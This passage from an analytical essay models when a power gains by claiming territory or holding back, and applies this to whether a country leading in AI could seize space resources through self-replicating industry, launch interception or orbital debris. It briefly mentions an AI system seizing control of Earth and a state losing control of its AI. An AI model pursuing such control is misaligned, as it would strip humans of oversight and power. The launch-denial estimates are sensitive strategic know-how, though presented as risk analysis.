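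Claiming territory is also somewhat easier to reverse than building a factory. A government can abandon a claim and stop paying to enforce it, though it may not recover the money already spent or the goodwill of states that objected. A government therefore gains less by waiting to make a claim when it can more easily withdraw later.

### When ownership pays for itself

A claim is worth making only if it is worth more than it costs to enforce, which in the model means p·s1·V must be greater than E. Demsetz (1967) used a similar comparison in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* to explain why some communities develop private property in land and others do not. He argued that new property rights appear when the gains from having them become larger than the costs.

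His main example came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on Indigenous hunters around Quebec. Jesuit accounts from the 1630s and 1640s contain no evidence of private landholding. People hunted mainly for food and for the few furs their families needed, so one hunter's success did little harm to others. The European fur trade made furs more valuable and hunting more intense. By the early eighteenth century, groups were dividing the land among themselves, and an account from 1723 describes hunters marking their grounds by cutting their crests into trees.

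Similar rights did not develop on the south-western plains, where no animals had comparable commercial value until Europeans brought cattle. The plains animals also wandered over long distances, so a boundary would have taken a lot of effort to enforce and would have protected little. Forest animals stayed in small areas, which made it practical for a family to own the land where the animals lived.

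Crude oil followed the same course. According to *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, an article in the Cato Journal, oil was mostly a nuisance to farmers before Edwin Drake drilled a successful well in Pennsylvania in 1859, and people made little effort to define who owned it. Better refining and rising whale oil prices then made it worth owning.

Demsetz's theory fits the pattern of the five territorial cases, but it only partly explains when holding back is rational. A claim that covers its costs may still be worth less than waiting, as the widget factory shows. The owners in his theory could also expect their community to stop others from interfering. States have no such authority above them, so a claimant has to provide most of the enforcement itself, and E can be much higher.

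### How a race can use up what the racers want

The value of 73 in illustration B assumes that the power can simply take its nine-tenths. If others could get there first, everyone would have a reason to spend money on arriving early, and some or all of the 73 would disappear.

Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* shows how this happens with a plot of frontier land. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year on an existing farm in the East. On an empty plot in the West, they would earn ten more each year than the year before. The best time to move is the year when they would earn 200 there too. But if the land belongs to whoever occupies it first, somebody will move a year early and accept a loss of ten to own the plot. Somebody else will move two years early to get there first, and so on.

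At an interest rate of 10 per cent, this competition goes on until a farmer moves ten years too soon. That farmer earns 100 less in the first year than he would have in the East, 90 less in the second, and so on. Over the ten years, these losses exactly cancel all the extra income the land will later bring in compared with the Eastern farm, so the land makes nobody better off, including the farmer who ends up owning it.

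Haddock took this argument from the economist Yoram Barzel. Anderson and Hill's *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) applied it to American homesteading, in which settlers rushed to claim public land. The survey *Original Assignment of Private Property* lists their article among many economic studies that criticise first possession as inefficient.

Within a country, the government can prevent the waste by taking ownership of all the empty land and auctioning it when it becomes useful. Bidders then have no reason to occupy it early. Haddock mentions the Moon, the deep seabed and Antarctica as places where this problem may arise, but no government has authority over the states that might claim them. He concedes in a footnote that if governments can take ownership of unowned resources, they will race each other to do so.

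A shorter period of ownership would also weaken the incentive to rush. For example, an inventor whose patent will expire after some years has less reason to spend heavily on being first. The temporary safety zones in the Artemis Accords resemble such a time-limited right.

Racing sometimes has benefits. *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard, 2026) argues that homesteading brought millions of people into particular areas and so established American sovereignty there without military force. In the model, the rush would lower E. A government might then prefer an early and apparently wasteful settlement to a later claim that it had to defend with troops. The colonists on Howland, Baker and Jarvis did something similar on a tiny scale.

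How much a race wastes also depends on how close the competitors are. If a leader is so far ahead that nobody else can reach the territory for decades, it doesn't need to hurry and can keep most of the gain. When two powers are nearly level, both can lose by racing, so they have more to gain from agreeing that neither will claim the territory.

### The risk of conflict

A claim may also start a fight. Let r be the probability that it provokes a conflict, and C what the conflict would cost the claimant. If the risk is the same for an early claim and a late one, reserving is better when:

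(1 − p)(E + rC) > k + p(s1 − s2)V

The expected loss from conflict works like an extra cost of enforcement. A power that waits avoids this loss whenever the land turns out to be worthless. If the odds that the land is valuable are changed to even in illustration A, claiming is worth 17 and reserving 14. Adding a 10 per cent chance of a conflict with a loss of 100 reduces the value of claiming to 7 but that of reserving only to 9, so waiting becomes the better choice.

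The risk may not stay the same. Rivals may have built stations by the time of a late claim, or have become strong enough to resist it. They may also have become so much weaker that they would not try. If r1 is the risk of conflict for an early claim and r2 the risk for a late one, the condition becomes:

(1 − p)E + (r1 − p·r2)C > k + p(s1 − s2)V

If a power that holds back has an even chance of making its claim later, the risk of conflict favors claiming early only if a late claim would be more than twice as likely as an early one to start a conflict.

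Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some peaceful settlement that both would prefer to war, even if one side is much stronger. A power considering a claim should therefore ask why it and its rivals would fail to reach a settlement, as well as how much a war would destroy. They may misjudge each other's strength or determination, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep to the settlement.

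### Does a power that has plenty need more?

If each addition of territory is worth less to a power than the last, V will be lower for a power that already has plenty. That favours restraint, because enforcement costs the same while the share at stake is worth less. In the even-odds version of illustration A, without the risk of conflict, reserving becomes better than claiming once V falls below 40. In illustration B, V would have to fall below about 10 before the power no longer wanted to claim. Having plenty is therefore a weak reason for restraint when the new territory is very valuable and easy to take.

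Diminishing returns can also apply within the territory. If the first tenth is worth more than the last, a power that claims late but still gets a few good sites loses less by waiting. Suppose the value of a share rises with the square root of its size. In illustration B, the one-tenth that the power gets from a late claim would then be worth about 32 per cent of V. Reserving would be worth about 19 instead of −0.2, though claiming would still be worth about 77.

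The effect reverses if a latecomer would get nothing, because the first few sites are then the most valuable and the power would lose all of them by waiting. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, notes that scholars of international politics commonly assume leaders see the elimination of their state as very bad compared with gaining more land. Leaders who feel that way may claim something early as insurance, but would have less reason to claim everything.

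Territory can also have increasing returns. In Fearon's model, two states bargain over land, and the land each gains makes it stronger in the next round. The larger state gradually takes all or nearly all of the smaller one's territory if a little more land greatly improves a state's chances in war, but the two usually settle into a stable division if it makes little difference. A power should therefore consider what its share would let it take next, as well as what the share itself is worth. If each gain helps it make the next, diminishing returns may not set in for a long time.

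### Accepting limits to win consent

The reasons so far for a leading power to hold back have only been to save itself money or trouble. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, gives a political reason. He argues that a state that wins a great war suddenly has a surplus of power, and can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions that they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the leader has to accept some limits on its own power to win their consent. In return, it gets an order that suits it and may last after its advantage shrinks.

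Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, when it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the postwar financial institutions. It tried to tie other countries to these bodies while keeping itself as free as possible, but it could not avoid some limits on its own conduct. He thinks a larger gap in power makes such a bargain easier to reach, because the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and weaker states have more to fear without an agreement.

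This adds a benefit, B, to the left side of the original inequality, where B is the value of other states' consent to a power that holds back. In illustration B, that consent would have to be worth more than 73.2, nearly three-quarters of the value of the whole territory. Consent can decide a close case, but it would have to be very valuable to outweigh a large and certain prize.

A power that only reserves its rights may not win much consent, since everyone knows that it can claim later. A treaty offers more, and it can also reduce what the leader loses by waiting, because the leader's late share need not fall if nobody else may claim in the meantime. In illustration B, a treaty that kept the late share at 0.9 would raise the value of reserving from −0.2 to 71.8, almost as much as claiming. If the leader could also keep its rights without paying for a presence, as the Antarctic Treaty allows,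 reserving would be worth 73.8, more than claiming. This works only if the treaty lasts and the leader believes that its rivals will obey it.

### Why a growing leader's promise is hard to trust

The other states must also believe that the leader will keep its word. A commitment problem arises when two sides would both gain from an agreement, but one will later have a reason to break it and nobody can force it to comply.

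Powell describes how this can lead to war. Suppose a weak state will soon be strong. Its rival could attack while it still has the advantage, so the weak state promises to share future gains if the rival leaves it alone. But the rival can foresee that the weak state will be able to demand better terms once it is strong, and may prefer to fight now, even though war will destroy something both want. The danger comes from a large, rapid shift in the balance of power. In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift from one period to the next is larger than the amount the two sides would save by not fighting.

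In one version of his model, a patient state prefers to fight a rising rival if the drop in its chances of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that would survive a war, exceeds the fraction the war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the state prefers to fight once its chances are due to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no drop is large enough to make fighting worthwhile. This offers some reassurance about states with nuclear weapons, provided each correctly judges how destructive the war would be.

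*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that in the standard models a rising state does not start wars, because it gains by letting its power grow. The paper adds that real states have not always behaved this way, and cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that fought. Still, a growing power that takes nothing may only be waiting until it is stronger.

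The same thing can happen with empty territory. If the leader in illustration B could later take 95 per cent of the land instead of 10 per cent, because its lead is growing, reserving is worth 76.3 and claiming 73. The leader then holds back even without a treaty, fear of conflict or concern for what others think. But it will have a stronger reason to claim later, when taking almost everything will be worth 87 after enforcement costs. It will keep a promise of restraint only if it would lose more than that, through lost consent or conflict, by breaking it. Its growing strength may meanwhile reduce both losses.

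Ikenberry answers that institutions can make promises harder to break, especially between democracies. Other governments can see how a democracy reaches its decisions and can try to influence them, and ties built up over years are hard to undo. He finds that the attempt of 1815 was limited because most of the states were not democracies and could not bind themselves well. The American institutions founded after 1945 lasted much longer and continued after the Soviet threat ended.

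But the United States was already far ahead in 1945, and it had good reason to secure its advantages before other countries recovered. A leader that expects its lead to keep growing has less reason to bargain now, since it can expect better terms every year. A leader in AI could have a lead that is both large and growing rapidly. Ikenberry is probably right that a large lead can make restraint easier to negotiate, but Powell is probably also right that a rapidly growing one makes promises of restraint harder to trust.

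Rivals may not wait to find out whether the leader will keep its word. If they expect it to take nearly everything later, they have a reason to claim what they can now or to attack while they still have a chance, even if the leader has not yet claimed anything.

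## What could the leader in AI gain by taking space resources first?

In the model of claiming and waiting, the choice depends heavily on what the territory may be worth and how much of it a latecomer could still get. The solar system may be worth more than all the land governments have ever claimed, but nobody knows what share a latecomer would get.

A space resource grab means taking control of energy, matter or sites beyond Earth before others can, with or without a legal claim. Most of the value is in sunlight. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and nearly all the rest passes into empty space. A country or company that built collectors in space could in principle have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

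### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, makes the economic case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the piece speculative, and some of its steps are stronger than others.

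| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth | Physics |
| Machines will be able to collect much of the rest | A guess about engineering, though no known law of physics forbids it |
| Whoever has most of the energy will produce most of the output | An economic assumption, which fails if raw materials run short first |
| The leader in AI will produce more than half of world output | A growth model and a comparison with the industrial revolution |
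| The leader will reach the resources while it is still ahead | A guess |
| The leader's share of space will at least match its share of output | A guess |

The growth model starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do all human work, physical work included. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Davidson represents this with a formula:

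Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Under this formula, larger economies grow faster. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else, trading together, has 40 per cent. The larger group's share rises to 86 per cent by the time its output has grown tenfold, and to 98 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

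A country with less than half of world output could not do this alone, because the others could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States now has about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. One historical case is weak evidence for a forecast, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. The formula also gives infinite output on a definite date, so it can describe real growth only for a limited time.

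### Keeping a lead or creating one

Eventually the leader would reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. Taking space resources first could prevent that. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources before its growth slowed, its rivals could later learn everything it knew and still have only a tenth of the energy.

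For space to make an existing lead permanent, the leader wouldn't need to take more than its share, but it would need to hold what it took for a very long time. The losers might still do well in absolute terms, since even a tenth of the Sun's output is over 200 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But they would have to live beside a much stronger power.

Davidson's bolder claim is that space could turn a modest lead into dominance. A country with 60 per cent of world output might take more than 90 per cent of the resources in space. He thinks this is plausible but does not try to settle it. One would normally expect that country to get about 60 per cent of the resources, especially if other countries can see what will happen to them if they get nothing. For the leader to do much better, the race would have to be winner-takes-all, so that being slightly ahead brings nearly all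 the resources.

### Self-replicating industry

The most likely source of such a dynamic is machinery that builds more of itself. If two countries start with identical factories in space and their factories double at the same rate, the one that starts earlier stays ahead by a fixed multiple until the materials run out. The leader's share at that point depends only on how many doublings fit into its head start:

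| Time to double | 3-month head start | 1-year head start | 5-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54% | 67% | 97% |
| 3 months | 67% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 month | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The doubling time for physical capital is a guess. Davidson estimates about a year soon after AGI, and thinks it could be weeks at the limits of technology.

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining and manufacturing needed to build more. Jordan Stone, who studies space and AI, estimates that a swarm would have about 80 times its original collecting area after four years, so a rival that noticed a $500 million project four years late would need $40 billion to match it. Stone gives the builder about a 20 per cent chance of passing the project off as ordinary asteroid mining for a time.

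However, a rival with the same machines would have no reason to wait a year before using them, because few other investments could pay as well. A head start of several years therefore needs another explanation, such as secrecy, a large gap in technology or an obstacle that keeps the rival from launching. The number of machines might also double more slowly as it grew, if they ran short of a rare material or could not get rid of their heat.

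Two swarm owners might not be able to share the Sun peacefully either. Collectors close to the Sun can shade those farther out, so each would want to build inside the other's orbit, until the heat became too great for the materials. The owner with the better design might then win, even if it started second.

### Scarce sites and blocked launches

A leader could also take the best places. Lunar ridges with near-constant sunlight are scarce, and so are the most useful orbits around the Earth. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, October 2026) calls taking them first "soft lock-out". It estimates that this would add $49–73 billion, or roughly 5 to 7 per cent, to what later countries pay for a presence in space worth about $1 trillion. That would inconvenience a rival but not stop it. Scarce locations matter a lot for a first lunar base, but they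 seem to matter much less for an industry that can use the whole solar system.

Blocking launches would matter far more, because a country can't build anything in space without first launching something from Earth. Stone and colleagues consider a "hard lock-out", in which weapons in orbit destroy rivals' rockets as they climb. They estimate that such a system would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford that, and it is already planning a similar system, Golden Dome, to shoot down missiles.

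The estimate assumes that rivals launch only from today's fixed sites, but a country that expected an attack would presumably look for others. It could also jam the interceptors or strike back. The interceptors do not exist yet, as Scoles reported in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (2026). The lead in launching rockets would come sooner. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to lock others out but not to use it.

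A cheaper method would be to fill low orbits with debris. Fin Moorhouse estimates the risk and cost in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). A rocket leaving the Earth now has about one chance in two million of a fatal collision, because it crosses the crowded orbits in minutes. If somebody released 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized particles there, the risk would rise to an average of ten fatal collisions per launch, and only about one launch in 22,000 would get through. Lifting the particles would cost $6 billion at roughly today's prices.

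These figures are deliberately pessimistic and leave out shielding. A thin metal sheet mounted a short distance outside a rocket's wall shatters small fragments before they hit the wall. If shielding stopped 99 per cent of the dangerous particles, about nine launches in ten would survive 6,000 tons of debris, and a little over a third would survive 60,000 tons. For nine in ten to survive 60,000 tons, crews would also have to avoid much of the remaining debris. Moorhouse concludes that rockets would more likely than not get through. Debris would also wreck the satellites of the country that released it, and other governments would have time to notice thousands of tons of sand going into orbit.

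Scarce sites look like a weak source of a winner-takes-all dynamic, debris looks like an unreliable one, and interceptors look affordable but untested. Rapid self-replication could create that dynamic without any of these three, but only if rivals start late.

### How long would other countries have?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) lists races for resources beyond Earth among its "grand challenges", developments that would force governments to make important and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Other challenges on the list include new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that rely on AI.

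They argue that if recent trends continued, the research effort of AI systems would grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. Once the two were roughly equal, AI would add so much research that a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. The argument assumes that trends in computing power and software will continue, which they may not, but it does not depend on any particular space technology.

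Governments would not speed up to the same degree. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon nearly ten years after Luna 2 crashed there, and diplomats took more than seven of those years to agree on the Outer Space Treaty. If the technology had advanced ten times faster, astronauts would have landed within a year of Luna 2, when diplomats might still have been discussing what to put on the agenda.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI could help with some of this work. But they think some agreements, including those to share power after AGI, are possible only before it arrives. They therefore want governments and researchers to start now on designing a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth.

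### Would the contest be over before it reached space?

Stone divides the competition into three stages. In the first, a country, company or AI system might gain control of the Earth through superior AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, somebody might gain control of the solar system's energy in the second stage by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins that stage either, the competition moves to other stars.

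Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30 per cent, with almost nothing left for the stars. Stone expects work on a swarm to start between 2035 and 2060 and take at least another 20 years. All these figures are one researcher's subjective estimates. The order of the stages is more useful than the percentages, because it shows that space resources matter only to a country that has stayed in the race on Earth.

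A serious objection is that a leader able to take the solar system might already dominate without it. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, while about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. In the example above, the leading group went from 60 to 98 per cent of world output by growing a hundredfold. If its energy use grew in step with output, the group would need less than 1 per cent of that sunlight. By the growth model's logic, the leader would therefore dominate long before it exhausted the Earth's resources.

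Moorhouse makes a similar point about debris. A country might send self-sufficient machines to the Moon and then use debris to stop others from following, but the rest of the world would have strong reason to unite against it. If it were strong enough to withstand that opposition, it could probably have dominated Earth directly.

The objection is weaker against the claim that space could make a lead permanent. Dominance on Earth would last only as long as the leader stayed ahead in technology, but control of most of the Sun's energy could outlast that technological lead. A country behind on Earth might also try to catch up in space, although it would need to launch a large industry without the leader stopping it.

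A space industry would also be easy to damage, at least early on. Satellites follow predictable paths, and a collision with even a small object at orbital speed can destroy one. Forethought's 2026 discussion of data centres in orbit covers this danger and the appeal of stronger, almost constant sunlight. Such data centres would make sense only if Starship brought launch costs down to about $100 per kilogram or less, perhaps a tenth of Moorhouse's rough figure for today. As long as the machines in space needed chips or spare parts from Earth, a rival could also attack the factories and launch sites that supplied them.

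### Would the technology stay with the leader?

Davidson's biggest uncertainty is how quickly other countries could copy the leader's discoveries. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for much of the last century partly because they could adopt technology others had already developed. Copying has been quick in AI too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training methods and improving on them.

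Davidson expects AGI to spread technology further by default. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI company would earn the most by working with them, for example by having its AI direct German workers in German factories. The robots made in those factories would be in Germany, and so would the robots they built. The US government could forbid such trade, but that would make the United States poorer in the short run and might send the business to China.

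So if the leader behaved like an ordinary market economy, its rivals would probably be ready for space soon after it was. With a three-month lead and factories that double every year, the leader would get a 54 per cent share (see the first column of the table of head starts). To get much more, it would have to keep its discoveries to itself or make its machines multiply much faster.

Davidson thinks two kinds of leader might make that effort. The first is a group of allied countries. Democracies could extend their current export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states, or China and its partners could try to outgrow the democracies. The second is a small group that could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to run it. Both differ from a normal government deciding whether a territory is worth its cost.

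A company could keep its secrets more easily, but it would start with far fewer machines. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Its capital must double nine times to overtake everyone else's, which means doubling every month if the monopoly lasts another nine months. Its own government would also have strong reasons to step in. Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the world.

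### Beyond the solar system

The Sun is one of more than 100 billion stars in the galaxy, so control of the solar system might be valuable mainly as a way to reach the rest. *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, estimates what that would take. In their plan, self-replicating machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. The mining takes 31 years, with 99 per cent of the material coming in the last four. The swarm then launches probes to other galaxies, where each probe builds copies of itself.

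The six hours in the title are how long the Sun would have to shine to supply the launch energy. The probes could reach more than 100 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and about 4 billion at 99 per cent of the speed of light. The expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach.

A rough calculation supports the energy figure. The Sun gives off about 8 × 10³⁰ joules in six hours, and a kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules. Ignoring losses, six hours of the Sun's output could launch about 600 billion tonnes, or several thousand tonnes for each galaxy within reach at that speed. We can only guess whether anyone can build a probe that slows down after millions of years and starts an industry from local rock.

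Leaving early would gain the leader surprisingly little, because a rival could overtake it with faster probes. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs about 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. A rival that left 20 years later at twice the speed would get there first. A small difference in speed matters much more over longer distances. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. If the first probe travelled there at half the speed of light, one just 1 per cent faster could leave almost 50,000 years later and still arrive first. This gives some support to proposals to delay expansion until people have thought about it properly.

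A leader that wanted the stars for itself would therefore have to stop others from launching fast probes. Stone thinks the owner of even a primitive Dyson swarm might do this by using its energy against them, and Davidson thinks a country with over 99.9 per cent of the solar system's resources could plausibly come to control everything beyond it. If they are right, a country that won control of the solar system would gain far more than the Sun's energy. But a leader that shared the solar system with a capable rival could not secure the stars simply by setting out first.

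## Do the reasons for holding back in Antarctica and on the Moon apply to a leader in AI?

At least seven considerations helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from claiming land in Antarctica or on the Moon. Most of them would restrain a leader in AI today, but fewer would once machines could build industry in space cheaply.

| Reason for holding back | Does it hold today? | Would it hold with cheap automated industry? |
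|---|---|---|
| Little present value | Yes | No |
| High cost of keeping others out | Yes | Only against a rival of similar strength |
| Fear of counterclaims | Yes, because rivals are close behind | Only if rivals can still reach space |
| A rival already present | In Earth orbit, but not yet on the Moon | Yes, if the rival's industry can grow too |
| The ability to claim later | Yes | Not if arriving first brings a lasting advantage |
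| Prestige | To some extent | Less, as the leader needs other countries less |
| Existing commitments | Yes for land, doubtful for resources | Weakly |

### What the resources are worth, and what they cost to hold

In 1956 Eisenhower asked what the United States would get for the expense of an Antarctic claim. SpaceX would struggle to answer the same question about space today. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that its plans for AI in orbit and settlements on the Moon and Mars relied on unproven technology and might never be profitable. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves in court, but SpaceX's building plans also suggest that the value is still on Earth. *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (Uko, 2026) reports that the company hopes to be making satellites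 with one gigawatt of AI computing a year by late 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that it plans about 13 gigawatts of data centres on Earth in 2027.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects far more in the long run. In August he told investors that robotic factories on the Moon could let humanity grow to "1,000 times the economy of Earth" (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). The company's space business had just lost $542 million in a quarter.

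Nobody knew what Antarctica was worth either, but its value was unlikely to change suddenly. Automated industry could change the value of space quickly, because machines could build most of what they needed from local material. Musk hopes that SpaceX's Starship rocket will one day carry a million tons a year into orbit. Launching a billion tons of equipment at that rate would take a thousand years, but a 1,000-ton factory that doubled in size every year would reach a billion tons in 20. Nobody has built such a factory, and SpaceX's own plan for the Moon still involves sending chips from Earth.

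The cost of staying would fall as well. Every Antarctic station depended on relief ships, and the US Navy could not say how many stations would be enough to establish a claim. A lunar factory that made its own spare parts would not need relief ships. A leader in space could also exclude others just by using a resource, without making a claim or posting a guard. A mine empties the crater, and a solar collector shades whatever is behind it. Staying somewhere does not in itself keep others out, as Australia learned when the Soviets built in its Antarctic sector, but an Antarctic station used up almost nothing that anyone else wanted.

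This would work only until somebody fought back. Cheap industry would also make weapons cheap, so keeping out a rival with similar machines could cost as much as ever.

### Rivals who could respond in kind

American officials expected that a US claim in Antarctica might prompt a Soviet one. A leader in AI has the same worry about any rival that can match what it does, and its rivals are currently close. The best Chinese models with downloadable weights are only months behind the best public models. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger. But if factories in space doubled every year, a lead of a few months would bring little more than half of the resources.

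A leader's allies might also oppose a claim in space, for fear of being excluded next. In his essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If growth favours the larger group, 51 of them can trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who sees this coming may prefer that nobody start. Similarly, if an alliance took the solar system for itself, its members would see that a majority of them could later exclude the rest.

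Davidson doubts that this would stop a determined group. A shared ideology might hold the alliance together, or its members might use AI to make promises they could not break. A single country has even less to fear, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. This reason for caution therefore applies mainly to alliances.

Dulles changed his mind in 1958 because only force could have removed the Soviet stations from Antarctica. China already has satellites in orbit and plans to land people on the Moon about two years after the Americans return. A Chinese base with a few astronauts would do little to limit an American industry that doubled every year, but a Chinese factory that could also double would limit it a great deal. A country that is behind in AI therefore has a strong reason to land even a small factory early, and the leader has a reason to stop it.

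### Would the leader still be able to choose later?

Between 1954 and 1958 the United States put off its Antarctic claim three times and lost almost nothing by waiting. The territory was still there after each delay, and the treaty then removed the danger that another country would claim it. In the model of claiming and reserving, a latecomer could get a share close to the first mover's.

A lasting first-mover advantage would undo this reason for holding back. In Forethought's essay on preparing for an intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which increased its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. That advantage was temporary, but the land still makes Russia powerful. They also think a star system would be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers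 might keep it for good. If factories in space doubled every month, a power could lose nearly everything through even one postponement of the kind Eisenhower allowed.

As in the model, a leader can still wait without losing its advantage if its lead is growing, but not if it expects rivals to catch up. A short lead is therefore dangerous. Rivals are close enough to respond to a grab, which gives the leader a reason not to attempt one, but it may also think this year is its last chance.

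### Prestige and promises

In the 1960s both superpowers wanted newly independent states to think well of them, and those states would have resented a claim to the Moon. A leader in AI also needs other countries, but for a more practical reason, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making advanced chips. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. They would lose much of that power once the leader could make everything itself.

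Prestige can also encourage a grab. In a memo quoted in Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers*, Musk called a million satellites "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star. People who share that ambition would see holding back as a failure.

The Outer Space Treaty may not forbid mining, and it is easy to leave. In the five historical cases, earlier commitments seem to have mattered less than how useful the territory was. Some Americans already want to drop the treaty. Pirate Wires (2026), an American media company, promoted an article that calls for ending the treaty so that people can settle space.

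International law may affect the leader's rivals more than the leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a grab clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. Even if the leader was ready to break a rule, it could help the others agree on when to act.

### Sabotage before the lead is secure

A leader in AI might have to expect an attack, whereas nobody at the National Security Council seems to have feared that the Soviet Union would attack the United States for claiming Marie Byrd Land. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable a rival's AI project before it can give that rival lasting dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that attacking the other would lead to its own destruction.

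Their reasoning starts with the country that is behind. If its rival builds and controls a vastly more capable AI, the rival can dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. The weaker country has good reason to interfere in either case, and large data centres are hard to hide and harder to protect. It can begin with spying and covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort strike the buildings. A government that expects this may decide that a bid for dominance is not worth starting.

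Hendrycks and colleagues write about AI projects, but a grab for space resources would depend on the same data centres, as well as chip factories and launch sites, all of which are on Earth for now. If the risk of an attack is high today and will be lower once the leader is stronger, waiting is the leader's better option in the model.

The threat works best when both sides know what would provoke an attack. In Antarctica, a provocation would have been easy to identify, because countries announce their claims publicly. An industry in space would grow one factory at a time, and no single factory would be worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage, and to separate dangerous AI projects from ordinary services. Nobody has set such a threshold for space, but one way would be to limit how much energy each country may collect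 there.

Moving the computers into orbit would make them harder to disable, because they would be spread across a million satellites instead of housed in one large data centre. But a rival might be more willing to attack them, because destroying the satellites would kill nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities because an attack would then kill fewer people.

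The standoff is not meant to last for decades, and in space it probably could not. Once the leader had enough self-sufficient industry beyond Earth, attacking its launch sites would no longer stop it. Rivals would know this and might attack early, on weak evidence. The threat of sabotage could give governments time to reach an agreement, but it might also start the war it was supposed to prevent.

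### Enough for a leader that shares

Unlike Antarctica, space also offers enough for every country to become enormously richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a leader should much prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

This is true only if the leader's aims have diminishing returns. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much, the two offers have exactly the same value. But suppose that each tenfold increase in resources is worth as much to the leader as the one before. Suppose also that the solar system holds a billion times what the leader has now, and that losing the race would leave it with what it has. The whole prize is then worth nine steps of ten, and a mere 1 per cent of it is worth seven. The leader should gamble only if its chance of winning everything is higher than this:

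| Guaranteed share | If value rises in proportion to resources | If every tenfold increase is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 20% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 78% |

A leader with the aims in the last column should accept a guaranteed one-fifth share even if it is 90 per cent sure of winning. Even a leader certain to beat its rivals would lose very little by giving some of them a share, so a slight risk of war would be enough reason to share.

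Most people's ordinary wants probably fit the last column fairly well, since anyone can make only limited use of another thousand robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that societies tend to spend a larger share of their income on safety as they grow richer, which suggests that richer societies are less willing to gamble.

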